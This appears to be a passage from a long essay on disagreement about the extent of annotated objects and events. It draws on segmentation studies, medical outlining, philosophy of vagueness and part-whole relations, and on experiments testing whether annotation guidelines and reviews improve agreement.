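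How far apart the "one level deeper" rule places boundaries also depends on the length of the video. When Kang and colleagues applied the rule to recordings lasting hours, their final set had a boundary about every three minutes, compared with an average gap of 1.65 seconds in the ten-second clips.

### Coarse and fine events

Psychologists have studied the level of detail directly by asking people to divide the same film into the largest units that seem natural and then into the smallest. *The Shape of Action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) explains that the small units group into the large ones, forming a hierarchy like the parts of a bottle.

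In *IBES*, which describes a tool for writing instructions from videos, participants divided a video about a notebook into an average of 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine segments, and one about a pump into 6.1 or 18.1. The fine divisions had two and a half to three times as many segments as the coarse ones. The two text annotators differed by about as much, though nobody had asked one for large units and the other for small ones.

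The description of an animation can also change how many boundaries viewers mark. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, people who believed an animated map showed days marked 12.21 boundaries on average, while those who believed it showed years marked 9.82. But the standard deviation was more than 9 in both groups, so the description explains only a small part of the variation across people and maps.

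People agree on some boundaries more than others. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that the more viewers marked a boundary in a film, the stronger a separate group of people tended to rate it. In the long jump, people might widely agree on the change from running to jumping and disagree mostly about smaller changes.

Since fine events fit inside coarse ones, Shou and colleagues tried adapting the consistency errors that Martin and colleagues had designed for photographs. These errors don't penalise a division for being finer than another. Shou and colleagues abandoned the idea because good and bad results received similar scores. A boundary in a senseless place could count as a finer division of the event and so go unpenalised.

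These studies measure granularity better than extent, because their annotators divided up a video but didn't have to decide what a named event included. For example, someone asked to cut "the long jump" out of a sports broadcast would have to decide whether it starts with the run-up or at take-off.

### Medical outlines

*A Small Note on Variation in Segmentation Annotations* (Ørting, 2020) divides the variation between medical outlines into errors, different interpretations of the task, and ambiguity in the image. Errors include accidental clicks. Annotators may interpret the task differently when they outline a brain tumour, with some including edema (swelling) and others leaving it out. Ambiguity can come from a poor signal. Only the differences in interpretation are extent disagreement.

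At an online workshop, Ørting asked people to outline mitochondria, small structures inside cells, in three electron microscope images. Of about 45 participants, 21 uploaded at least one image. Some missed mitochondria or marked extra ones. To remove poor work, Ørting measured agreement between every pair of participants with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. He dropped anyone whose median score on an image was below 0.9, which removed four to six outlines per image.

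Most of the remaining disagreement lay in a narrow band matching what Ørting calls the cell boundary. He concludes that people probably interpreted the task differently, with some including the boundary and others only the interior. This is plausible, but careless tracing also produces a narrow band of disagreement around an object, and he doesn't report asking participants what they meant to include. The evidence would be stronger if individual participants had consistently included or excluded the boundary all the way round.

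The filter could also remove a reasonable interpretation. The glass of the hallway mirror and the whole framed mirror have a Dice score of 0.81. If most people had outlined only the glass, the filter would have discarded those who included the frame, treating them as poor annotators. It kept both interpretations of the cells only because the disputed band was thin.

Experts disagree as well. *When Experts Disagree* (Geshvadi, So et al., 2025) compared two experts' outlines of blood vessels in 66 brain angiograms, which are X-rays taken after an injection of contrast dye. It used a score called clDice, which measures how much of the centre line of each expert's vessels lies inside the other expert's outline. The mean score was 0.835, where 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.888 when centre lines instead had to lie within 2.5 pixels of each other to count as matching. Small differences in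 position therefore explain roughly a third of the shortfall.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether a vessel was there at all. Geshvadi and colleagues circled regions in 100 small patches and asked a group of clinicians and imaging experts, including the two who had drawn the outlines, whether each region contained a vessel. When both experts had marked a vessel, 90% of the answers were yes. When only one had, the figure was 76% or 84%, depending on which expert. This suggests that many of the disputed vessels were real and that one expert had left them out. But in the ten patches where neither expert had marked a vessel, 36% of the answers were yes, so circling a region may encourage people to see something in it.

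### Edges that nobody can see

Even when experts agree that a structure is present, its edge may be hard to find. *Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares outlines by several experts in three collections of images. It calculates the area that some but not all experts included, as a share of the area that any of them included. Each collection has outlines of a larger structure and a smaller one inside it.

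| Images | Larger structure | Disputed | Smaller structure | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | apparently the whole prostate | 20.0% | apparently its transitional zone | 39.0% |
| Photographs of the back of the eye | optic disc | 17.3% | optic cup | 53.6% |
| Spinal cord MRI | white matter | 13.8% | grey matter | 45.7% |

These shares can't be compared directly with agreement between two people, because the disputed area can only grow as more experts contribute. The difference between larger and smaller structures is more informative. Size explains only part of it, since a boundary error of the same width takes up a greater share of a smaller object. Multiplying the shares by the average areas shows that the disputed area is also larger in absolute terms for the zone inside the prostate, at about 11,300 pixels, than for the whole prostate, at about 8,800.

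The disputed band was often wider where the image was uniform and had no clear edge to follow. In parts of the prostate it was up to 80% wider than average. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016) say in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* that for several kinds of image, including scans of blood vessels, the true answer can't be deduced from the image alone.

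Uncertainty about where a tumour ends is a different problem from disagreement about whether a mirror includes its frame. A sharper scan or a tissue sample could in principle show the tumour's edge, whereas everyone can already see where the frame ends. But two doctors might agree exactly on which tissue is tumour and which is swelling, and still disagree about whether to include the swelling in the outline. More information about the tissue wouldn't settle that unless they also knew what the outline was for. One outline can involve both problems, since the outer edge of the swelling may also be hard to see.

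Users of published datasets often can't tell how large either problem is. *Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* finds that at least 16 of 18 segmentation competitions at a 2023 medical imaging conference used several annotators, but only six of those quantified the disagreement. One reported only that volumes could differ by 5–30%.

### What recurs

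In all three domains, one annotator's answer often fits inside another's. One might mark "chronic kidney disease" where another marks "severe chronic kidney disease", the running and jumping where another marks the whole long jump, or the interior of a cell where another marks the whole cell. Annotators can therefore agree on a common core and still get low scores for exact agreement. Allowing for small errors of position raises the scores but doesn't remove the disagreement.

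The evidence that people disagree about what to include is strongest where they didn't have to trace anything, as when they divided texts or when ten people accepted or rejected boundaries. The evidence is weakest for medical scans. Ørting's exercise suggests that people did disagree about what to include, but the angiography results mostly concern vessels that only one of the two experts marked, and the wide disputed bands often occur where the edge is hard to see.

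## Is there a correct boundary to find?

Measuring the hallway mirror would not show whether its frame is part of it. If the mirror still has one correct boundary, at least one of the two annotators has made a mistake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is anything to discover in similar cases.

### A rabbit or its parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". Suppose the linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations, and the speaker agrees when, and only when, a rabbit is in view. "Gavagai" then matches the one-word sentence "Rabbit", which means roughly that there is a rabbit here.

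The word might still refer to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, rather than to rabbits. The speaker would give the same answers in each case, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and its current stage. Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to part of one.

The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" favours the whole rabbit only if the linguist has already translated the local word used in the question as "same". If the linguist instead translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answer fits rabbit parts equally well. Quine argues that the linguist can always make an adjustment like this, so the speaker's answers never settle what "gavagai" refers to.

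In practice the linguist chooses "rabbit", assuming the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their parts. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses later remarks in which Quine insists that this choice has no objective basis. For Quine, only what people are disposed to say could make one translation correct, and here their dispositions fit several translations.

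Two annotators who share a language have an easier task than the linguist, because they can ask each other about the frame. But pointing helps them no more than it helps the linguist, since anyone who points at the middle of the glass is also pointing at the framed mirror.

### A thousand and one cats

Even if we know that a word refers to whole objects, it may be unclear exactly which object it refers to. *Many, but almost one* (Lewis, 1999) begins with the philosopher Peter Unger's example of a cloud, a swarm of droplets that thins out towards the edge. Many collections of droplets, each slightly different at the edge, are equally good candidates for being the cloud. There is just one cloud, but we would have to count many if every candidate qualified, and none if we rejected them all for being equally good.

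Unger called this the problem of the many in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* notes that P. T. Geach published a similar puzzle the same year. In Geach's puzzle, a cat named Tibbles sits alone on a mat and has 1,000 hairs. Geach argues that Tibbles is a cat and that, for each hair, all of Tibbles except that hair is also a cat, which makes 1,001 cats. All of Tibbles except one hair would clearly be a cat if someone plucked that hair, and plucking a hair doesn't create a cat, so it must already be one.

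Lewis rejects that argument, because plucking the hair only turns most of a cat into a whole cat. But he thinks the puzzle returns when Tibbles is shedding and the loose hairs are neither definitely part of the cat nor definitely not. If all 1,000 hairs are loose, and each can be counted in or out independently, there are 2^1,000 candidates, a number with 302 digits.

One of Lewis's solutions is to accept that all the candidates are cats. Because they overlap almost completely, they are "almost one", which is close enough for ordinary counting. A benchmark would set an IoU threshold for how much overlap is enough, but Lewis would leave the cut-off undecided. He also warns that in a long series where each thing is almost identical to the next, the first and last can be entirely separate.

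This solution works for small differences at an edge, including drawing noise, but not for the mirror, since the glass and the framed mirror have an IoU of only 0.69. Lewis gives an example closer to the mirror, in which a man called Fred has a house with an attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it could equally well count as Fred's house. They share a great deal, but Lewis says they don't overlap enough to be almost identical.

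### A fact that nobody can know

Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, defends the view that statements made with vague words are true or false even in borderline cases, though we can't know which. According to *Can vagueness cut out at any order*, Williamson holds that our language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation. If so, the frame either is or isn't part of the mirror, whatever annotators think.

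The main argument for this view comes from logic. Suppose someone claims that "the frame is part of the mirror" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if the frame is part of the mirror, and false if it is not. So if the sentence is not true, the frame is not part of the mirror, which makes the sentence false and contradicts the claim. Anyone who wants to keep the claim without the contradiction has to give up part of classical logic, or the ordinary link between a sentence's truth and what it describes.

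Williamson explains our ignorance by the way words get their meanings. A word's boundary depends on how people use it. If they had used it slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere and nobody would have noticed. Someone who placed it correctly would therefore have done so by luck, and wouldn't know where it was. This explanation fits the mirror best when opinion is almost evenly divided, because only then would a slight change in usage move the boundary from the edge of the glass to the edge of the frame. If almost everyone included the frame, we could presumably know that it was part of the mirror.

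Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, replies that defenders of this view must make it believable that sharp boundaries exist, and must also explain why we can't locate them or even conceive of what locating them would involve. The first is hard to do for the bottle in the earlier experiment, because novices split about evenly on whether its handle belonged to it, and it is difficult to see how such divided usage could have determined one answer.

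Williamson responds to balanced cases by treating a statement as false unless usage makes it true. This rule would make "the handle is part of the bottle" false. But "the bottle consists only of what remains without the handle" has no more support from usage, so the rule would seem to make it false too, and the two statements can't both be false.

Even if Williamson is right that there is a hidden boundary, nobody could know where it is, so a reviewer checking masks could not use it to show that an annotator had put the line in the wrong place.

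### A choice that nobody made

Lewis thinks there is no hidden boundary, because people never decided exactly what "cat" or "house" applies to. Investigation can't settle the matter, since "we never decided how the answer would depend on secret facts". He calls this semantic indecision and considers it sensible, because making every word precise would be useless work, if it were even possible.

People can still say true things with undecided words. If someone says a famous architect designed Fred's house, it doesn't matter whether "house" includes the garage, as long as the architect designed both. Lewis takes his general rule from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who called it the method of supervaluations. A sentence is super-true if it is true under every way of settling the undecided words, and super-false if it is false under every way. If it is true under some and false under others,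 it is neither.

The glass of the hallway mirror is 40 cm wide, and the frame adds 5 cm on each side.

| Sentence about the mirror | Glass only | Glass with frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hangs in the hall | true | true | super-true |
| It is 40 cm wide | true | false | neither |
| It is 60 cm wide | false | false | super-false |
| It is either 40 or 50 cm wide | true | true | super-true |

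An unsettled boundary matters only when different ways of drawing it lead to different answers. Two annotators who disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame can both label the photograph "mirror" and count one mirror in it. Their answers will differ if they have to draw a box or a mask, or estimate the mirror's width.

In the last row of the table, "it is either 40 or 50 cm wide" is super-true, although neither "it is 40 cm wide" nor "it is 50 cm wide" is. Similarly, it is super-true that exactly one thing on the wall is the mirror, but "this is the mirror" is not super-true of any particular thing. Lewis admits that this is peculiar and compares it to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse.

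Another objection is that the method prevents us from stating the original problem. Each way of deciding picks one candidate, so the statement that the candidates have an equal claim is super-false. Lewis replies that listeners drop the rule when it would make nonsense of what a speaker means. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) argues against the supervaluation solution and for saying that the many cats are almost one. Even if that works for cats, it wouldn't help with the garage or the frame.

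A more practical difficulty is that someone has to decide which readings are allowed. Lewis accepts that the range depends on context and is somewhat indeterminate. Probably no reasonable reading of "mirror" includes the hook that holds it up, but some might include a shelf built into the frame. Lewis also thinks the rule shouldn't be applied when a speaker has presumably settled on one meaning, as with the two meanings of "bank". Someone who wants to replace a cracked mirror and keep the frame has also settled on one meaning, even if a listener can't tell which from the word "mirror" alone.

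### True enough for the purpose

A third view is that the correct boundary depends on what the label is for. A mirror's boundary should exclude the frame if the label is used to fix a depth camera's errors, but include it if the label is used to erase the mirror from a photograph. On this view, neither boundary is correct independently of a purpose. This is hard to apply when the purpose is unknown or there are several. A dataset made for general use, for example, will have labels that suit some users and not others.

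Ordinary conversation depends heavily on purposes. People call a car white despite its black tyres, without meaning that the tyres aren't part of the car. Linguists call this tolerance of exceptions non-maximality. Križ's *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality* gives the example "John read the books", which may count as true even if John skipped one, as long as that doesn't matter much. "John didn't read the books" is true if he read none of them. If he read half, neither sentence is true.

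According to Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistic theories, Križ's explanation is that speakers only have to say what is "true enough for current purposes". Križ sorts possible situations into groups whose members don't differ in any way that matters to the conversation. A witness can call a getaway car white even if its tyres are black, because for the witness's purposes it belongs in the same group as a car that is white all over. The two cars belong in different groups for a film crew that needs a car with no other colour on it.

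Erbach, Alexandropoulou and colleagues, in *Putting summative predicates into context*, study this tolerance in colour words. People call the European Union's flag blue, for instance, although it has yellow stars. *Partial/total predication and plural non-maximality* argues that context also affects how much of a thing must be wet or dry before we call it that, and that the word doesn't fix the amount.

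The wording of a sentence also matters. Paille (2024) points out that "the white flag is green" sounds contradictory, while "the flag is white and green" doesn't. In the second sentence, people readily take each colour to cover only part of the flag.

Spector, in *Non-Maximality and Homogeneity within the RSA model*, connects this work with supervaluation. He proposes that people judge a sentence true only if it is true on every candidate meaning relevant to the question under discussion. On this view, the purpose removes some readings, and indecision among the rest means the sentence has to be true on all of them.

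This also means that true descriptions of a thing are a poor guide to its extent. Someone who asks for a mask of "the white car" almost certainly wants the black tyres included.

### When part of a part is not a part

Asking what is part of what may not settle extent, because "part of" has more than one meaning. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, 1987) finds that English speakers use the phrase for six different relations. These differ in whether the part's function requires a particular position, whether the part is the same kind of thing as the whole, and whether it could in principle be separated from the whole.

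| Relation | Example | Position depends on function | Same kind as whole | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component and object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member and collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion and mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff and object | steel, bike | no | no | no |
| Feature and activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place and area | oasis, desert | no | yes | no |

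Although we would expect "part of" to be transitive, a part of a part is not always part of the whole. A carburettor is part of an engine, the engine is part of a car, and the carburettor is part of the car. But Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, while the arm is not part of the department. Winston and colleagues explain that "part of" is used in two senses here, since the arm is a component of Simpson but Simpson is a member of the department. They think the relation is always transitive when the sense stays the same.

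A door has a handle and a house has a door, but "the house has a handle" sounds wrong. The linguist D. A. Cruse suggested this is because the handle's function is to move the door, not the house. Winston and colleagues reply that a Venturi valve works only within a car's carburettor, but people accept that the car has one. They prefer another of Cruse's suggestions, that people take "has" to mean attachment, and the handle isn't attached directly to the house. "The door handle is part of the house", which doesn't use "has", sounds fine.

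Their theory is hard to refute, because one can explain almost any failure of transitivity by finding another sense of "part" or "has". But it does show why people rarely have to decide in everyday speech whether a mirror's frame is part of the mirror. An earring is attached to an ear but is not part of it, while a finger is both attached to a hand and part of it. "The mirror has a frame" is true whether the frame is only attached to the mirror or also part of it.

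Masks can't settle this either, because they show only whether one region's pixels lie inside another's. In a photograph of the Philosophy Department, the pixels of Simpson's arm lie inside the department's mask, even though the arm isn't part of the department.

### Counting broken forks

Children face a version of Quine's problem whenever they hear a new word. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that they begin with a whole-object assumption, taking the word to name a whole object rather than one of its parts. *How Special are Objects?* describes the same bias, but reports that three-year-olds tracked and counted some things that aren't objects, such as holes, just as well as they did objects. The bias helps explain why a child would settle on "rabbit", but it doesn't help with the mirror, because the glass and the framed mirror can both count as whole objects.

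Young children also count differently from adults. In 1990, Elizabeth Shipley and Barbara Shepperson showed preschoolers pictures of forks, one of them broken into separate pieces, and asked them to count the forks. Most counted each piece as a fork. Wagner and Carey (2003) ran similar tests on three- to five-year-olds and adults, with events as well as objects, and found that children tended to count whatever was separate in space or time, even when asked to count something else.

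Shipley and Shepperson thought that children simply tend to count separate things. But later researchers found the same pattern without asking children to count. When children were asked who had more shoes, someone with two whole shoes or someone with one shoe cut into thirds, nearly 80% of their answers went by the number of pieces.

Syrett and Aravind (2021) argue in *Context sensitivity and the semantics of count nouns* that nouns such as "fork" leave open what counts as one fork, and that adults are better than children at using context to decide. They predicted that adults would sometimes accept broken objects too. In one experiment, 32 adults judged sentences such as "Both girls have a fork" when one girl had only part of a fork. The adults accepted these sentences 65.7% of the time, compared with 100% when both objects were whole.

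That average combines two groups with opposite judgments. Syrett and Aravind report that 72% of the adults accepted such sentences at least nine times out of ten. For the overall figure to be as low as 65.7%, the others must have rejected them almost every time. Individuals were consistent but disagreed with one another, as people also seem to do about where a bottle or a mirror ends.

In another experiment, some adults saw the instruction "Count the spoons". Others read that the speaker was going to eat soup and wanted them to count "the spoons I can use". The second group included broken spoons less often. This fits the view that what counts as a spoon depends on the purpose, but the words "I can use" already exclude useless spoons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the purpose.

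*The role of pragmatic context in children's quantification of parts and wholes* reports five experiments in which stating the speaker's goal left most of the difference between children and adults unexplained. The difference was largest when the matching pieces of an object appeared together. The researchers think adults in that case reason that a speaker who wanted the pieces counted would have said "pieces of fork". *When and why parts count* offers a rival explanation. Some children denied that a piece was a fork but still counted it as one, perhaps because they couldn't yet add a half. If so, counting tasks overstate how loosely children use the word "fork".

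### Clusters in the world

Three writers have debated online whether any boundary is as good as another if purposes can move it. Their debate was about which things a category covers rather than how far a single thing extends. In "Where to Draw the Boundary?" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a list of fish that includes dolphins is mistaken, even though people choose what their words mean. In his view, a useful category groups things that share many properties, so that someone who learns a few of a thing's properties can predict the rest.

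Scott Alexander took a different view in "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014). He argued that an ancient kingdom might reasonably class whales as fish if the same officials managed both, without getting any fact of whale anatomy wrong. He compared categories to national borders, which people can draw for many reasons. He applied this mainly to gender, arguing that kindness to transgender people is a good reason to classify them as they ask.

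Zack Davis replied in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019) and later essays. He accepts that our purposes affect which properties we care about, but he thinks that once we have chosen the properties, the facts determine which things resemble one another in those respects. If people redraw a boundary for some other reason, such as sparing someone's feelings, listeners who rely on the word will make worse predictions. Alexander can accept this, since he treats accurate prediction as one benefit to weigh against others. They disagree over whether benefits unrelated to prediction can ever justify moving a boundary.

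Lewis has a related idea, which philosophers call reference magnetism. He thinks some things are by nature better candidates than others for a word to refer to, and that the word refers to the better candidate unless we do something to prevent it. He says this doesn't help with Tibbles, because no natural dividing line separates one collection of hairs from the rest.

The mirror has two such dividing lines, the edge of the glass and the outer edge of the frame, and both are useful for prediction. The edge of the glass predicts where a person will see a reflection, and the edge of the frame predicts what will come off the wall when someone lifts the mirror. Davis's test therefore rules out an extent such as the glass plus the left half of the frame, which predicts nothing of interest, but it doesn't determine which of the two extents annotators draw is correct.

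## What can annotation guidelines settle?

A guideline writer can decide whether the label for a mirror covers only the glass or also the frame, as long as the choice suits the labels' purpose and every annotator is told. The writer doesn't have to discover whether a mirror really includes its frame. Setting such rules is harder for a large dataset, which contains hundreds of kinds of object, many with parts that nobody thinks about until an annotator reaches them.

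### Writing the rules

Benenson and colleagues wrote more than 150 slides of policies for their Open Images masks. A general policy covered problems common to all objects, such as transparency or something standing in front of the object. Class-specific policies specified, for example, whether a belt is part of a pair of trousers, or whether ice cubes are part of a drink. The team wrote 42 of these for 200 classes, because similar-looking classes could share a policy. Annotators used the cat policy for dogs and bears, including its rule on whether a collar is part of the animal. The general policy was enough for another 100 classes, such as frisbees and volleyballs.

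The annotation tool displayed the relevant policy beside each object. Annotators also had to pass a test before they started, because the researchers had found that people given only documents were slow to produce good masks.

Even with detailed written guidelines, the Open Images team avoided some of the hardest cases. It made masks for only 300 of the 600 categories that had boxes, and it dropped some of the others because it couldn't write a clear policy for them. The team's example is the nose, since it is hard to say which pixels of a face belong to it. Some of the consistency of the finished masks therefore comes from leaving out such categories.

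Guidelines can also give annotators a test to apply to whatever they see. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, by Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), which describes a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, defines a "person" as any human who "would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary". Someone sitting on a bench is therefore a person, while someone on a skateboard or in a wheelchair is a "rider". A cyclist who has got off is a person if both legs are on the same side of the bicycle.

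The leg test determines which label a human gets, but not what counts as part of the human. A longer version of the definition adds a rule for this that the published version lacks. Anything the person carries, such as a backpack, belongs to the person, but a trolley that touches the ground does not. Annotators can usually see whether something touches the ground, so they should rarely disagree. The rule can still give odd results, such as including a wheeled suitcase in its owner's mask only while the owner lifts it over a kerb.

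Some rules exist mainly to save work. Cordts and colleagues count a hole in an object as part of the object so that annotators can draw each object as one simple polygon. Annotators therefore label a driver seen through the window of a closed car as "car". Cityscapes' *dataset overview* gives the example of leaves in front of a house or the sky, where everything between the leaves counts as tree. The same rule would settle the underwater volunteers' dispute over the hole in a mug's handle. But anyone who trains a model on these labels to count people in traffic needs to know that most drivers aren't labelled as people.

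Long definitions can also leave gaps. In Cityscapes, the label for a sidewalk includes its kerb, but the label for grass and soil "may also include a possibly adjacent curb". Two annotators could follow that wording and still label the same kerb differently.

A materiality rule lets annotators ignore a part that is too small to matter. CAM2, an image project at Purdue University, has such a rule in its guidelines, which it mostly copied from PASCAL VOC's 2007 guidelines. The rule requires a bounding box to contain every visible pixel of the object, unless the box would have to become much larger to include a few more pixels (under 5%), such as those of a car's aerial.

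Suppose a car fits in a box 400 pixels wide and 150 high, and its aerial rises another 60 pixels. Including the aerial makes the box 40% larger, and the two boxes have an IoU of 0.71, below the strict threshold of 0.75. If the aerial is 2 pixels wide and the rest of the car covers 45,000 pixels, masks with and without it have an IoU of 0.997. A rule that lets annotators leave the aerial out therefore matters far more for boxes than for masks. Annotators also don't have to decide whether an aerial is part of a car, since they can leave it out of the box either way.

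Annotators can also record several extents instead of choosing one. *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark*, by Menze and colleagues (2015), describes BraTS, a collection of brain scans used to compare segmentation methods. Experts label the swelling and each kind of tumour tissue separately, and the benchmark scores three nested regions: the whole tumour including the swelling, the tumour core without it, and the active part of the core, which takes up contrast dye. Two doctors who disagree about whether "the tumour" includes the swelling can therefore use the same labels, as long as each specifies the region. Nesting doesn't make the regions' edges easier to see, and the Dice scores, which measure overlap between the experts' outlines, were only 74% to 85%, depending on the region.

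This works only if there is a reasonable set of parts to label. *pascal parts*, which describes part labels added to PASCAL VOC's photographs, gives only an outline of the whole object for classes such as boats, because their parts vary too much from one boat to the next.

Guidelines often include examples as well as rules. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) wrote instructions for outlining surgical instruments in video from inside the abdomen. The instructions define an instrument as an elongated, rigid object that someone places inside the patient and moves from outside. A needle doesn't count, because the surgeon moves it with another instrument. The illustrated version shows real images with red crosses over needles, bandages and metal clips, which annotators might easily mistake for instruments.

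The guidelines count a hole in an instrument as part of that instrument, even if another instrument is visible through the hole. This rule needs an exception for trocars, the tubes through which other instruments enter the body. When the camera is inside a trocar, the tube's opening takes up much of the image, so nearly everything in view would count as trocar under the general rule.

Finally, a guideline can let annotators reject a phrase. Carion and colleagues allowed this in making the SAM 3 data when a phrase was ambiguous or didn't pick out anything annotators could outline. For videos, they also kept a list of phrases that earlier annotators had found impossible to mask, and removed those phrases before other annotators saw them. This keeps unclear labels out of the training data, but someone using the finished model can still type them. Rejection also depends on annotators noticing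 the ambiguity, and a person who has always thought of the frame as part of the mirror has no reason to reject "mirror".

### Do better instructions help?

Rädsch and colleagues tested three versions of their instructions.

| Version | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | definitions and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | counterexamples and some uncommon cases added |
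| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | pictures and rare cases added |

They hired 156 annotators from four professional companies and 708 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each company and the marketplace had the same 234 images annotated four times under each version of the instructions, which gave 14,040 annotated images. Each annotator saw only one version, and the researchers answered no questions about the instructions. They compared the annotations with high-quality reference outlines and counted an image as a severe error if any instrument in it had a Dice score of zero.

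The extended text made no significant difference. Across the five providers, the median change in severe errors was an increase of 0.4%, and the median Dice score didn't change. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five, by 14% to 52% compared with the extended text. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between images and annotators, the odds of a severe error with the illustrated version were 0.37 times those with the minimal text.

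The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the extended text and covered more rare cases. Every provider also received the three versions in the same order, so a provider may have become better at organising the work, even though the annotators were different each time.

The illustrated version helped annotators find the right objects, but once they had identified an instrument, it made no significant difference to how well the outline fitted. The study is therefore weaker evidence about extent than its title might suggest. Mistaking a needle for an instrument is an error about whether the word applies, which a picture with a red cross can prevent. All three versions included the rule that holes belong to the instrument, so the experiment couldn't show what annotators do without such a rule.

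The type of annotator mattered more than the instructions. The odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for professionals as for Mechanical Turk workers.

A project can also pay someone to check the masks afterwards. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) tested this at four annotation companies, where 34 experienced workers reviewed the annotators' masks and changed any they thought were wrong. When the annotators and reviewers had one of the two longer versions of the instructions, the median Dice score didn't change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained. Annotators with the illustrated instructions did much better without review than annotators with poorer instructions did with it.

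Reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, which may explain much of this. If an instruction is unclear, a reviewer may misread it the same way the annotator did and approve the mistake. Reviews were more likely to improve annotations of images with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments, where a second look could reveal something the annotator had missed.

The later study seems to extend the earlier experiment. It used the same collection of surgical images and the same three versions of the instructions, and it also had 708 workers from Mechanical Turk, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier study.

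Evidence from radiotherapy bears more directly on extent. Doctors planning treatment outline the visible tumour, then a larger volume that includes tissue where cancer may have spread unseen, and a still larger one that allows for movement and errors in positioning the patient. A doctor can't find the edge of the second volume by looking more carefully, so doctors can agree on it only by following a rule, such as adding a fixed margin or stopping at a particular bone or muscle.

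*A review of interventions to reduce inter-observer variability in volume delineation in radiation oncology* (Vinod, Min and colleagues, 2016) concludes that guidelines, teaching, and giving doctors an automatic outline to correct all reduce the variation between doctors' outlines. *Uncertainties in target volume delineation in radiotherapy* (Segedin and Petric, 2016) finds that, for most kinds of tumour, this variation is the largest source of uncertainty in the whole radiotherapy process, and recommends keeping strictly to guidelines.

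These reviews make it more plausible that written rules can settle how far a structure extends when the people applying them already recognise what they see. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Doctors who correct the same automatic outline may agree partly because they all leave the same errors in place, and doctors who follow the same guideline will agree even if its margin is too small.

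Unlike Rädsch and colleagues' study, an experiment with text included a group with no rules. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) divided 60 people into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but without guidelines.

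| Group | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with guidelines | 0.78 |
| Criteria, without guidelines | 0.15 |

Telling people to apply criteria didn't improve agreement until they knew what the criteria were. This is consistent with the finding that longer text didn't help with surgical instruments, because even the shortest instructions there included a definition and the main rules. A first clear rule may well help more than the details that follow it. The effect on masks could be smaller, though, since labeling hate speech doesn't involve deciding which parts belong to an object.

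### Why 90% and 80% are hard to compare

Pairs of Open Images masks painted under the written policies had a mean IoU of 90%, against about 80% for COCO, but it is unclear how much the policies contributed to the difference. Every painter had them, so nobody knows how well the painters would have agreed without them. The tool, the time spent and the objects also differed. The painters worked full time and had instructions to aim for near-perfect masks, and Benenson and colleagues had already excluded categories that were hard to define.

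Their other results suggest that the tool and the time spent matter a good deal. The same pool of annotators, following the same policies, also made masks by clicking on errors in a model's suggestions. Clicking took 34 seconds per object on average, compared with 138 for painting. The clicked masks had a mean IoU of 84% with painted masks of the same COCO objects. COCO's original polygons, whose annotators didn't have these policies, scored 82%.

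| Masks compared on COCO objects | Same policies? | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Two painted masks | yes | 90% |
| Clicked and painted | yes | 84% |
| COCO polygon and painted | no | 82% |

Changing the tool under the same policies therefore lowered the score by six points, while the polygons, made without the policies, scored only two points lower than the clicked masks. The policies may have added more than two points, since quick clicking could have hidden some of their benefit, but the table gives no reason to think they added ten.

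Suppose every object had a disputed part that made up a tenth of it, and half of all pairs of annotators disagreed about whether to include that part. A policy that ended all of these disputes would raise the mean IoU by only five points, but it could still be well worth writing.

A fair test would give two randomly chosen groups the same tool and objects, but give the policies to only one group. Researchers could then compare how often people within each group disagreed about whether to include a particular part.

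### Whether to remove the disagreement

All of these rules are meant for projects that aim for one answer. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply the one view set out in the guideline. In descriptive annotation, researchers want to know what different people think, so they encourage annotators to use their own judgement. The experiment in which Martin and colleagues let people divide photographs however they liked was descriptive, while the Open Images policies are prescriptive.

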